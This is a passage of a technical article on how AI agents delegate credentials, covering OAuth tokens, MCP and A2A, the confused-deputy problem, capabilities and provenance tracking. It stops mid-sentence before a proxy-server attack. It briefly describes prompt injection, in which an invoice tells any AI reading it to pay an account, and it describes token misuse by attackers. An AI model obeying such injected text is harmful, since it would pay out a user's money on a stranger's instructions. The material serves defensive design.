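# Forwarding credentials between software agents: the confused-deputy problem and capability-based alternatives

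## How one program comes to act with another's authority

In computer security, delegation means that one program acts on data or services with permission that belongs to someone else. For example, a budgeting app reads its user's bank transactions, or a printing service fetches a customer's photos from the site that stores them. The program must present a credential, such as a password, key or token, and the service receiving it uses that credential to determine what to allow. If the program passes part of the job to a second program, the second program also needs a credential, and the easiest one to give it is the one that came with the request.

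Suppose Alice, who works in a company's accounts department, asks an AI assistant to summarise November's invoices. The assistant has no access to invoices, so it hands that part of the work to a finance agent, another AI program the company runs. The finance agent can call a document store, which holds the invoices, and a payment service, which sends money to suppliers. Alice's task requires only the document store. Her request reaches the store through two programs, neither of which owns the invoices.

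### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Before the document store releases anything, it needs both authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines whether that caller may do what it asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the terms because each maps to a different failure. An agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. In Alice's case, the store might have proof that the finance agent is calling but no evidence that Alice may see the invoices.

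Authentication has two parts when an agent works for a person. One is confirming that the agent software is what it claims to be, and the other is authenticating the person and recording what she meant to delegate. South draws this distinction in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity).

### How OAuth issues a token

The older way to let a program act for someone was to give it that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text. It gained far more access than it needed, and the user could not limit how long that access lasted. The user could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which also revoked access for all the others. A break-in at any of them exposed everything the password protected.

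OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document defines, replaced the password with an access token, a string that the program presents to the service and that is good for a limited time and a limited set of actions. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft of its successor, keeps the design and drops features that turned out to be insecure. It describes OAuth as "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol", so confirming who Alice is requires a companion standard such as OpenID Connect.

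OAuth has four roles. The user (the specification's term is "resource owner") can grant access to something. The client is the program that wants access. The authorization server checks who the user is, gets their approval and issues tokens. The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and accepts tokens. When the assistant contacts the finance agent, Alice is the user, the assistant is the client, the finance agent is the resource server and the company's login system is the authorization server. A program's role can change between exchanges, so the finance agent becomes the client when it calls the document store.

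The usual sequence runs like this:

1. The assistant sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, with a list of the permissions it wants and the name of the service where it will use them.
2. Alice logs in there and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with a temporary code. The assistant never sees her password.
3. The assistant presents the code to the authorization server and identifies itself.
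4. The authorization server checks the code and issues an access token.
5. The assistant sends the token to the finance agent along with its request.
6. The finance agent validates the token and, if it passes, does the work.

Alice takes part only at the start. Steps 5 and 6 can repeat until the token expires, and the authorization server may give the assistant a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without going back to her. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the result as authority on loan. The user consents once through OAuth, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never specifically pictured.

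OAuth leaves the format of the token open. It can be a string that the resource server looks up with the authorization server, or it can contain the information itself, under a signature. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardises a signed format after many commercial products had arrived at similar ones separately. Decoded, and with plain names in place of the web addresses that real tokens use, the main fields of the assistant's token might be:

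```
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "finance-agent",
  "client_id": "assistant",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.create",
  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server that made the token, and the subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority it represents. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The `client_id` identifies the program that received it. The scope lists the kinds of action the token permits. The expiry time (`exp`) is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. A full token also has a time of issue and a unique identifier.

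Under Bertocci's rules, the finance agent must reject the token unless the signature matches the authorization server's keys, the issuer is the expected one, the audience includes the finance agent, and the token has not expired. The agent then checks the token's scope. Each authorization server defines its own scope values, since OAuth specifies none, and the resource server enforces them.

This token has two scopes because Alice sometimes uses the assistant to pay suppliers, and she approved both when she connected it. The summary needs only `invoices.read`. Nothing in the token refers to November or to summaries, which is partly by design. Hardt and colleagues count it as an advantage that the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a token, so resource servers need only validate the tokens they receive. But this means the decision can come well before the request it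 ends up covering. A client can reduce this gap by starting with a narrow scope and requesting more when a service refuses a call, which Dissanayaka calls step-up authorization, but Alice's assistant did not do this.

### Bearer tokens, API keys and service accounts

None of those checks concerns the party that presents the token. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works the same way for anyone who has it. The `client_id` field shows that the assistant received the token, but the finance agent cannot tell from the token alone whether the assistant or a thief sent it. Hardt and colleagues therefore restrict who may see an access token to the authorization server, the client and the resource servers that should accept it, and they want tokens to be short-lived to limit the damage from a leak. They also recommend tokens that work only with proof of possession, a signature showing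 that the presenter holds a particular private key. Many deployments still use plain bearer tokens, as do most examples in agent protocols.

An API key is a cruder credential, a fixed secret string that a service gives to a developer or a program to send with every call. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, calls static API keys an antipattern for agents. The keys work for anyone who holds them, convey no identity, typically last a long time and are hard to replace. An API key also has no field for Alice, so if the finance agent uses one to call the document store, the store can base its decision only on the key.

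A service account belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own permissions. OAuth's counterpart is the client credentials grant, in which a program authenticates to the authorization server as itself and receives a token on terms someone arranged beforehand. No user takes part, so Bertocci's profile puts an identifier for the program in the subject field, where Alice's name would otherwise be. This works very well for a nightly backup but less well for the finance agent. An agent that serves the whole accounts department probably has permission to read every invoice in the company, and the document store could not distinguish a request made for Alice from one made for anyone else.

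### Agents and the protocols between them

An AI agent here is a language model together with a program that lets the model choose and call tools. In the loop described by Kasselman and colleagues, the program gives the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier calls as context. The model's output selects a tool, the program calls it and adds the result to the context, and this repeats until the task is finished or another stopping condition applies. A tool may itself be another agent.

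That loop differs from ordinary software in where the instructions come from. When a user clicks a button marked "Pay", the click is a clear, recorded act of intent. South points out that an agent has to work out what the user wants, and how much authority she meant to give, from free text and sometimes from images or a forwarded email thread.

Prompt injection is text that a user did not write but that, when the user's AI model reads it, causes the model to follow the text's author instead of the user. For example, an invoice from a dishonest supplier might contain a line instructing any AI that processes it to pay a certain account, and a model asked only to summarise the invoice may follow that instruction.

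Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to credentials, since an injected instruction could get it to disclose them. The surrounding program holds the credentials and adds them to the model's calls. This keeps the model from disclosing them, but the program may still add a valid credential to a call that an attacker chose.

Two protocols carry most of the relevant traffic. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external systems such as files, databases and search engines. An AI application contains an MCP client, which sends requests to an MCP server that offers data to read and tools to call. The main MCP development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP's initial design did not include authentication.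 Its current *Authorization* specification keeps authorization optional but builds it on OAuth 2.1, with the MCP client as the OAuth client and the MCP server as the resource server.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for connecting agents. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file describing what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, a message carries text or data between agents, and an artifact is what the task produces. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. Alice's assistant can see that the finance agent accepted and finished the job, but not which tools it called or with what credentials.

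Both protocols keep credentials out of the messages themselves. A request over HTTP, the protocol of the web, consists of headers, which are short lines of information about the request, and usually a body, which is the message. MCP requires the client to put its access token in a header of every HTTP request. In A2A, as Red Hat (2025) explains, agents likewise establish identity at the HTTP layer and not in the message, and A2A's own documentation from that year allows bearer tokens and API keys alike in the headers. A secret that travels this way is a transport-level credential. (Kasselman and colleagues use the similar phrase "transport-layer authentication" for something else: mutual TLS, in which the two ends of an encrypted connection prove their identities with certificates.)

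In the sample call that accompanies Model Context Protocol's July announcement, the body contains a request for a search tool to look for otters, and the headers repeat the tool's name so that network equipment can route the call without reading the body. An access token would go in another header. Because it is separate from the body, the token could be the same whether the body contained a search or a deletion. With the token above, the assistant would send the finance agent the same credential for "summarise the invoices" and for "pay the invoices".

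### What should travel with Alice's request

The assistant calls the finance agent over A2A, with that token in the header. The finance agent then needs a credential for its own request to the document store, which it makes over MCP. The token it received has the finance agent as its audience, not the document store. The protocols only partly specify how the finance agent should get the credential it needs. A2A leaves clients to obtain credentials outside the protocol. South observes that MCP authorization governs the link between client and server, and that how the server gains access to whatever lies behind it is a separate problem, which developers often solve with custom code.

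Surapani and colleagues describe the underlying issue as "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain". The delegation chain is the ordered series of parties through which authority has passed, here from Alice to the assistant to the finance agent. Whatever travels with the request at each step should allow access to November's invoices in the document store but prevent any payment through the payment service, even if one of those invoices contains an injected instruction to pay.

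The finance agent is a deputy, in the sense that comes from Norm Hardy's account of a compiler that misused its own permissions on a user's behalf. It could present any of four things:

- its own credential, from a service account or an API key;
- Alice's token, forwarded unchanged, which MCP's rules forbid;
- a newly issued token, which the authorization server makes out to the document store;
- a signed capability grant, which both identifies the November invoices and confers the right to read them.

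## The confused deputy and the case for capabilities

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy published the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years after it happened. He calls it "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

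### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The events ran in this order:

1. Tymshare installed the compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`, and could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff added code that counted which features of the programming language people used. It wrote the counts to `(SYSX)STAT`, a file name built into the compiler.
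3. To make that write possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
4. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`.
5. A customer learned that name and supplied it as the file for debugging output.
6. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and opened it. Debugging output replaced the billing records.

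The customer had no permission to write to the billing file and did not need any. Alan Karp (2022), a computer scientist who worked on access control at Hewlett-Packard, points out that the caller in such an attack only has to name the resource.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the incident to four conditions. A user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Those conditions fit both the loss of the billing file and the compiler's ordinary work. Customers presumably had no right to write to STAT either, and every compilation they requested caused a write to it. A more useful definition has to distinguish the writes to STAT, which Tymshare wanted, from the unwanted write to the billing file.

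### Why the obvious repairs fail

Hardy first considers having the compiler check the file name. It could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the debugging code was written before that name existed, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only `(SYSX)BILL`, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the staff would have to revise the compiler whenever they added another.

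The debugging code had also been correct when it was written, but became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its licence. To notice this, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy says that even then it is not clear what they should have changed.

Changing the operating system's rules did not solve the problem either. Each rule that let programs open another category of file made some secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke some working programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

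Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its licence and the customer who ran it. Tymshare meant the compiler to use the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the licence to write the statistics, but a request to open a file could not specify which authority to use. The operating system allowed the request if either source permitted it.

Tymshare then added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program select one of its two authorities. If the compiler selected the customer's authority before opening the debugging file, a request for the billing file would fail. This fixed the original case, but some applications needed more than two authorities, the system had kinds of authority that did not concern files, and the changes spread through the operating system. Hardy also notes that moving the billing records to a different directory would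 not have been enough, because STAT needed protection too.

### A capability in place of a file name

Tymshare's system protected files much as Unix does. Such systems typically give each resource an access-control list, which records who may do what to it, and check the requester against that list. A program therefore needs one mechanism to learn which file to write and another to get permission. Hardy takes this separation as a sign of bad design.

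A capability does both jobs. It is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and also grants the right to use it. (The closest thing in everyday programming is an open file handle, which the operating system gives a program after it has opened a file. Karp notes that the attack would fail if the caller had to supply one of these instead of a name.)

In simplified code, the compiler at Tymshare worked like this:

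```
compile(source, debug_name):
    out = open(debug_name, "write")
    out.write(debugging_messages)
    log = open("(SYSX)STAT", "write")
    log.write(usage_counts)
```

Both calls to `open` draw on everything the compiler is allowed to do. With capabilities, the program becomes:

```
compile(source, debug_file):
    debug_file.write(debugging_messages)
    stat_file.write(usage_counts)
```

Here `debug_file` is a capability that the customer passes in, and `stat_file` is one that Tymshare gave the compiler at installation. The compiler doesn't look up file names or check permissions when it writes. A customer who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for it and so cannot pass one, and the compiler no longer accepts a file name as an argument. The compiler has no capability for the billing file either, because its job never required one.

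A customer who did have a capability for the billing file could still pass it to the compiler, which would overwrite the records. In *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis on how authority spreads through programs, Spiessens (2007) does not count this as confusion. That customer could have destroyed the file without any help, and the mistake was giving them the capability.

By 1988 Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built entirely on capabilities. Its designers had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. Hardy writes in the article, without giving measurements, that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms.

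### Two arguments, two sources of permission

Karp (2022) raises two objections to a simpler fix, in which the deputy acts under the caller's identity so that it can reach nothing the caller could not. First, the deputy can use every permission the caller has, which violates the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Second, the fix works only when the call has a single argument. If there are several, some may need the caller's permissions and others the deputy's.

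In a message later the same day, Karp (2022) works through a service much like Hardy's compiler. The user chooses the input it reads and the output it writes, and the service also updates a billing record that only it may write. Suppose the service presents the user's credential for the input and output, and its own for the billing record. If it makes three separate requests, each with one credential, no confusion arises. But services often combine requests, for speed or reliability or because older software expects it. The enforcement point, the component that allows or refuses requests, then receives several resource names and two credentials, and has no way to match the credentials to the names. If the user has named the billing record as the output, the service's own credential permits the write.

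Requiring both credentials to permit every access would not help, because the user has no right to the billing record and ordinary billing would fail. The enforcement point needs each credential paired with the argument it applies to, and a system that supplies this pairing is, in Karp's words, "very close to a capability system".

The same difficulty appears when one service calls another. *From ABAC to ZBAC* (Karp, Haury and Davis, 2009) describes a user who asks a backup service to save some data. The backup service relies on a copying service, which takes references to a source and a destination. If the copying service acts under its own identity, it needs permission for both, and a user can name a source that the copying service may read but the user may not. If it acts under the identities of everyone upstream, it can use all of their permissions. With explicit grants, the user passes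 on permission to read the source, the backup service adds permission to write to the destination, and the copying service gets only those two permissions.

David Chadwick, the other main participant in the 2022 discussion, disputed Karp's argument on a mailing list about verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about their holder. He held that a correctly built verifiable-credential system cannot have a confused deputy. In his account, a gatekeeper in front of the service checks the user's credentials and never presents its own, and the work does not start unless the user's credentials are sufficient. Karp replied with the example of a translation service that reads one file and writes another. The component guarding those files treats the service as just another user making requests.

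Chadwick and Karp can both be right, since they describe different checks. Chadwick describes the finance agent's validation of Alice's token. Karp's argument is about the document store's check one step later, when the finance agent is making the request.

Karp accepts an OAuth request as a capability as long as the web address that designates the resource and the header that authorizes access stay together. Alice's token fits this only loosely, because its `invoices.read` scope covers invoices in general and the request body specifies which ones. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues warn that a grant covering many resources separates designation from permission again, and that this separation causes the vulnerability. They advise the holder to derive a narrower grant for the one resource and present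 that.

### Why lists and capabilities are not equivalent

A common objection to all this is that lists and capabilities record the same facts in a different order. The argument uses the access matrix, a table that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described, with a row for each party and a column for each resource. For Hardy's case it might look like this:

| | Customer's debugging file | STAT | BILL |
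|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, run by that customer | write | write | write |

Each column of the table is an access-control list, and each row is the set of capabilities that one party holds. Anyone can convert one form into the other, so the two designs seem equivalent.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this the equivalence myth. It argues that the table shows only which permissions exist at one moment. The table does not show how a program identifies a resource, how it uses a right, or how the entries may change. Access control lists and capability systems differ in all three.

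The most important difference between access-control lists and capabilities is how they handle designation, or referring to a resource. An access-control list is stored with the resource and identifies the parties that may use it. It doesn't give those parties a way to refer to the resource, so the system needs separate names, such as file names, that anyone can use whether or not they have permission. A capability is held by a party and refers to the resource, so it can serve as both name and permission. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no list-based system can have it.

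They also introduce the term ambient authority, for authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a Unix program opens a file, it doesn't specify which permission it is using, and the request succeeds if any of the program's permissions covers it. Karp, Haury and Davis illustrate the problem with a user who copies a file and gives the two names in the wrong order. Under ambient authority, the copy overwrites the original because the user has permission to write to both files. If the user could attach only a read permission to the first argument and only a write permission to the second, the reversed call would fail.

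Removing ambient authority is not enough by itself. Miller and colleagues compare permissions to keys. A deputy with one key labelled for billing and another from the customer can use each for its purpose, but if it tries every key on the ring at each door, it is as easy to confuse as before. Joining designation to authority removes the separate choice of key, because the deputy asks for a resource and selects the permission for it in a single act.

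Two further differences come from practice. List-based systems usually treat a user account as the party, so every program Alice runs has all of Alice's permissions, while capability systems give each running program its own set. And lists put the power to change permissions with whoever controls the resource, while capability systems leave it to each holder to manage what it has. Lists could in principle match capabilities on both points. Miller and colleagues knew of none that did. (Their paper also disputes the beliefs that capability systems cannot confine authority and cannot revoke it.)

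*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formalizes the argument by defining a small programming language and running it under two sets of rules. The access-control rules check permission when a program writes to a memory location. The capability rules check every value the program computes, and stop the program if it obtains a reference that it has no right to write through. Both prevent unauthorized writes, but the capability rules are strictly tighter, because a program under access control may still hold a reference it cannot use, for example to store it for someone else. Checking every value adds a lot of overhead, and Rajani and colleagues present it as an ideal model. Many practical systems instead rely on references that programs cannot forge.

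### What a deputy must still avoid

In a July 2026 discussion thread, *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system makes the vulnerability impossible. William Leslie replied that it does not. A deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one by name, which separates names from permissions again. Mark Miller, the first author of the 2003 paper, said its argument holds for a deputy that designates things only by capabilities. Many normal deputies do not meet this severe restriction. Miller thinks most of them are safe anyway, but the argument does not prove it.

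Miller pointed Karp to Spiessens's thesis, which examines the question with a model checker, a program that works through the possible behaviours of a system. The model has a client and a deputy, each with a file. Spiessens let everything except the deputy, including the files, behave arbitrarily, since in a capability system a "file" may be another program with the same interface. The checker looked for the most freedom the deputy could have while still using the client's file for the client and never substituting its own.

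It found one solution, which rules out seven actions. The deputy must not return its own file to a caller. It must not send that file to the client, to the client's file or to itself. If it sends the file to itself, the file looks like one a client supplied. The deputy also must not send the client, the client's file or itself to its own file, because that file might then pass a reference to itself back to the client. A programmer can follow all these rules, but the capability system does not enforce them.

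### A program that capabilities do not stop

Spiessens and Miller focused on whose file the deputy writes to, and Rajani and colleagues also ask who controls what it writes. In the language they define, every memory location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if it runs with at least the owner's level of authority. A program is a series of blocks, each with its own level, and they leave one block blank for the adversary to fill.

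Let *E*[*c*] be the program with adversary code *c* in the blank. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every *c* with which it runs to completion, and for every location *r* that the attacker would like to change, at least one of these holds:

1. The adversary has no control over *r*. With any other code *c′* in the blank, a completed run leaves the same value in *r*.
2. The adversary needs no deputy. Some code *c″*, running alone with the adversary's own authority, leaves the same value in *r*.

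In Hardy's case, runs that start from the same memory but use different source programs would leave different contents in the billing file, so the first condition fails. The second fails too, because the customer could not have written to that file on their own. Access control therefore permits the attack. Under the capability rules, the customer can never obtain a reference to the billing file. Any file the customer passes is one they could have written directly, so the second condition holds.

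A program has two locations, `inbox` and `ledger`. The adversary may write only to `inbox`, and the deputy may write to both. An exclamation mark means "read the contents of".

```
adversary { inbox := 42 }
deputy    { ledger := !inbox }
```

The program ends with 42 in `ledger`, but it would end with 41 if the adversary wrote 41, so the first condition fails. The second also fails, because no code running with the adversary's authority can write to `ledger`. The capability rules do not prevent this, because the adversary never has a reference to `ledger`, the deputy uses one it is entitled to, and only a number passes between them. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a web server to put hostile text into a database that the attacker cannot access.

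They give two variants. In one, the adversary sets a true-or-false value, and the deputy writes 41 or 42 to `ledger` depending on that value. In the other, a reference to `ledger` is already in memory when the program starts, and the deputy uses it to write the adversary's value.

Whether these are confused-deputy attacks depends on the definition. In the 2026 thread, Karp defines a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource somebody else designated. By that definition, the `ledger` program has no confused deputy, because the deputy's own code designates `ledger`. Miller and colleagues likewise limited their strongest claim to attacks in which a malicious party designates a resource it should not reach, and the formal result for Hardy's compiler supports that limit. Rajani and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts any influence that the adversary could not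 have had alone. For the owner of the ledger, the broader definition seems more useful, because the damage is the same whoever designates the file.

The broader definition needs an exception, because a customer who submits a longer program may properly get a larger bill and so influence the billing file. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer mark a block as endorsed, meaning that it intentionally acts on the adversary's input, and they apply the definition only to stretches of the program with no endorsed block. This separates the wanted write from the unwanted one, which the four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* could not do. However, it relies on the programmer to endorse the right blocks, because the definition does not check what an endorsed block does.

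With that exception, they prove that capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack if references to the protected locations that the attacker wants to change appear neither in the starting memory nor in the code of any privileged block that the programmer has not endorsed. These conditions ensure that unendorsed code never writes to such a location. Rajani and colleagues say the conditions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's repaired compiler has a built-in capability for the statistics file, so even it would violate them unless someone endorsed the code that writes the statistics.

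### Tracking where a value came from

To relax those conditions, Rajani and colleagues use provenance tracking, which labels each value with the least trusted party whose data went into it. A constant in the code gets the highest label, while a value read from `inbox` gets a label no higher than the owner of `inbox`. When unendorsed code writes to a location, the system refuses the write if the label on either the value or the reference is too low for that location's owner. In the program above, 42 has the adversary's label, so the write to `ledger` fails.

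This version misses the variant with the true-or-false value, because the adversary only determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42, and both constants are in the deputy's own code and have the highest label. Full provenance tracking adds a label for the current position in the program. When the program enters a branch or a loop, the system lowers this label to match the data that decided the branch, then restores it on exit. A write must also pass the test on this label. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language, with no conditions on the code or the starting memory.

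The results for the programs described so far, and for one harmless program, are:

| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Provenance of values only | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller supplies a reference to a protected file | attack succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Caller supplies a value that the deputy copies | attack succeeds | no guarantee | stopped | stopped |
| Caller's data decides which value the deputy writes | attack succeeds | no guarantee | no guarantee | stopped |
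| Reference to a protected location is already in memory | attack succeeds | no guarantee | stopped | stopped |
| Harmless copy from a less trusted location to a more trusted one | runs | runs | stopped | stopped |

*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) cautions that the proof is unconditional only relative to this formal language. The proof also covers only writes, so in Alice's case it would apply to a payment that a supplier's text had influenced, but not to an invoice that the finance agent read for the wrong person.

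Full tracking is also slower than tracking values alone. Both kinds of tracking stop the harmless program in the last row of the table, even though it involves no adversary, because it moves data from a less trusted place to a more trusted one. Ordinary business software constantly moves data this way. A finance agent that pays suppliers has to take the amounts from the suppliers' own invoices, and provenance tracking would block every such payment unless a programmer had endorsed the code that makes it.

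## What happens when a service forwards the token it received

Forwarding a token takes almost no code. The finance agent copies the authorization header from the assistant's request into its own request to the document store. This is called token passthrough, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls it an antipattern.

Alice's token has the finance agent as its audience, so a document store that follows Bertocci's rules will reject it. Forwarding works only if someone has relaxed that check. The company could have its authorization server list both services in the `aud` field, or it could configure the store to ignore the field. Some products have a setting for ignoring it, such as `allow_any_audience` in Apollo MCP Server. The setting is off by default, and Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* warns administrators to use it only if they trust every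 token from their OAuth servers, whatever its audience.

Suppose the company has turned on such a setting. The store checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, and finds `invoices.read` among its scopes. It then returns November's invoices, and Alice gets a correct summary.

### What goes wrong after the summary arrives

The document store now has a working bearer token for Alice. An attacker who has broken into the store or can read its logs could present that token to any other service that doesn't check the token's audience, perhaps the payment service. The attacker could also send the token back to the finance agent and ask for a payment. The finance agent would accept it even with a strict audience check, because the finance agent is the token's intended audience.

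Restoring the store's audience check would not fully solve this, because a store that refuses a token has still received it. The check stops an honest service from acting on a token meant for another service, but a dishonest one could still misuse the token. To prevent that, either the finance agent must not forward the token, or the token must be usable only by the assistant.

The forwarded token also gives the store the `payments.create` scope, although the store needs only `invoices.read`. The finance agent cannot remove the extra scope because any edit to the token would invalidate the authorization server's signature. Every service that receives the forwarded token therefore gets all the authority that Alice granted to the assistant.

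The store's log will be misleading too. The token has Alice as its subject and the assistant as its client, so the log shows the assistant reading invoices for Alice. The finance agent, which chose the invoices, does not appear in the log. If it opened four hundred of them by mistake, an investigator would start with the wrong program. The Model Context Protocol also describes a problem at the forwarding server, which may be unable to read a token issued by the service behind it and then cannot tell its own clients apart.

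Finally, each service may rely on the other to check the token. The finance agent only passes it along, so its developers may leave validation to the store, while the store's developers may assume that anything coming from the finance agent is already valid. Someone with a stolen token could then use the finance agent as a proxy to extract data. Forwarding can also let the assistant bypass the finance agent's controls, even when they work properly. If the finance agent hides suppliers' bank details or limits how many invoices a client can request per hour, the assistant can bypass these controls by sending the same token directly to the store.

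Model Context Protocol connects passthrough to the confused deputy because the receiving service may trust the token as if it came from the forwarding server. In Hardy's sense, this is a confused deputy only if the store gives the finance agent access beyond what the token allows. For example, the store might open archived invoices for any request from the finance agent's network address. Alice's request would then succeed on the finance agent's authority, even if she had no right to the archive. If the store checks only the token, the finance agent adds no authority to hers. Her authority has still gone to a service that should not have it, and it is broader than the job requires.

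### The MCP rules and when they arrived

MCP's current revision, dated 28 July 2026, forbids passthrough, and most of the relevant rules are a year older. Model Context Protocol's revision of March 2025 required servers to validate tokens but did not mention audiences. It did describe an optional arrangement in which a server kept a third party's token and gave the client a different one. The main rules came with the revision of 18 June 2025, which Model Context Protocol (2025) published with a warning against passthrough. Later revisions added to them:

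| Rule | Applies to | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name the intended server in a `resource` parameter when requesting authorization and again when requesting the token | client | 18 June 2025 |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | server | 18 June 2025 |
| Never pass on the token that the client sent | server | 18 June 2025 |
| Use a separate token, from the other service's authorization server, to call a service further on | server | 18 June 2025 |
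| Get the user's consent for each client before using a fixed client identity with a third party | proxy server | 18 June 2025 |
| Have the user authorize the server directly when it obtains a third party's token through a browser link | server | 25 November 2025 |
| Compare the issuer in an authorization response, if present, with the issuer recorded beforehand | client | 28 July 2026 |
| Store credentials separately for each authorization server, and never use one server's with another | client | 28 July 2026 |

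Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* currently bans passthrough and requires a separate token. The current draft on the protocol's official site keeps the July revision's wording on the `resource` parameter and the audience check, including the rule that servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens".

MCP bans servers from forwarding tokens they receive, but the finance agent isn't acting as an MCP server here. It receives Alice's token over A2A, then calls the document store as an MCP client. A different MCP rule stops her token, because it requires the store to reject any token issued for another service. If the store then called an outside storage company, the ban on forwarding would apply to the store.

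The `resource` parameter determines the token's audience. When the assistant sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, it includes the web address of the service it intends to call, and the authorization server writes that service into the `aud` field. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the parameter is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A malicious MCP server could direct clients to an authorization server that other services also use, then try the clients' tokens at those services. With the parameter, those tokens name the malicious server as their audience, so the other services should reject them.

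This requires the authorization server to support the parameter. Clients must send the parameter even if the authorization server does not support it, but such a server may issue a token with no useful audience. The MCP server must then verify in some other way that the token was meant for it.

The July 2026 rule about issuers addresses a related mistake, in which a client sends one authorization server a credential issued by another. In a "mix-up" attack, someone who controls one authorization server gets a client to send it a code from an honest one. The client can now detect this by comparing the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded before sending the user to the login page. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the rule among its minor changes, and lists no change to the passthrough rules.

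The rules don't cover every server. Authorization remains optional in MCP, and a server that runs as a local program on the user's machine should take its credentials from its environment instead of following the OAuth procedure. WorkOS (2026), which sells authentication software, reports that developers still widely omit both the `resource` parameter and the audience check. Passthrough is a documented option in at least one MCP server, which connects to Nextcloud, a file-storage system. Glama's *ADR-006* describes one mode that sends the client's token straight to Nextcloud and another in which the server gets and stores its own tokens.

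### How a server gets a token of its own

The June 2025 revision required servers to use a separate token but did not define a standard way for them to ask the user for one. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) notes that a server can authenticate the call with a password, an API key or an OAuth token, as any other program would.

The November 2025 revision added a way to ask, called URL mode elicitation, in which the server sends the user a link to open in a browser. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes the procedure. Suppose the document store keeps its files with an outside storage company:

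1. The finance agent calls the store, which has no token for Alice's files at the storage company.
2. The store replies with a link and an explanation, which the programs between it and Alice have to pass back to her.
3. Alice agrees to open the link, and her browser goes to the store. The store confirms that she is the user for whom it created the link.
4. The store redirects her to the storage company's authorization server, where she logs in and approves.
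5. The storage company sends a code back to the store, and the store exchanges it for a token and saves the token under Alice's identity.
6. The finance agent repeats its original call, and the store now uses its own token to fetch the files.

The finance agent never sees the storage company's token, and the storage company never sees the token the finance agent sent to the store. Without the check in step 3, someone could start the procedure, send Alice the link, and have her files connected to their own account.

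The procedure requires a person with a browser. It also makes the store responsible for all its users' tokens, so a break-in there may expose many accounts. If both services trust the same authorization server, the finance agent can avoid the browser step by exchanging Alice's token for a new one issued for the store.

### An approval that covers the wrong client

Model Context Protocol uses "confused deputy" for a second fault with a different cause. It affects proxy servers, which are MCP servers that connect many clients to one outside service. The document store is a proxy if it passes requests on to the storage company. It uses one fixed client ID with the storage company's authorization server, whichever MCP client is calling.

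The store also lets MCP clients register themselves automatically, a feature called dynamic client registration. Each client gets its own ID at the store, but the storage company sees only the store's fixed ID. The attack proceeds as follows:

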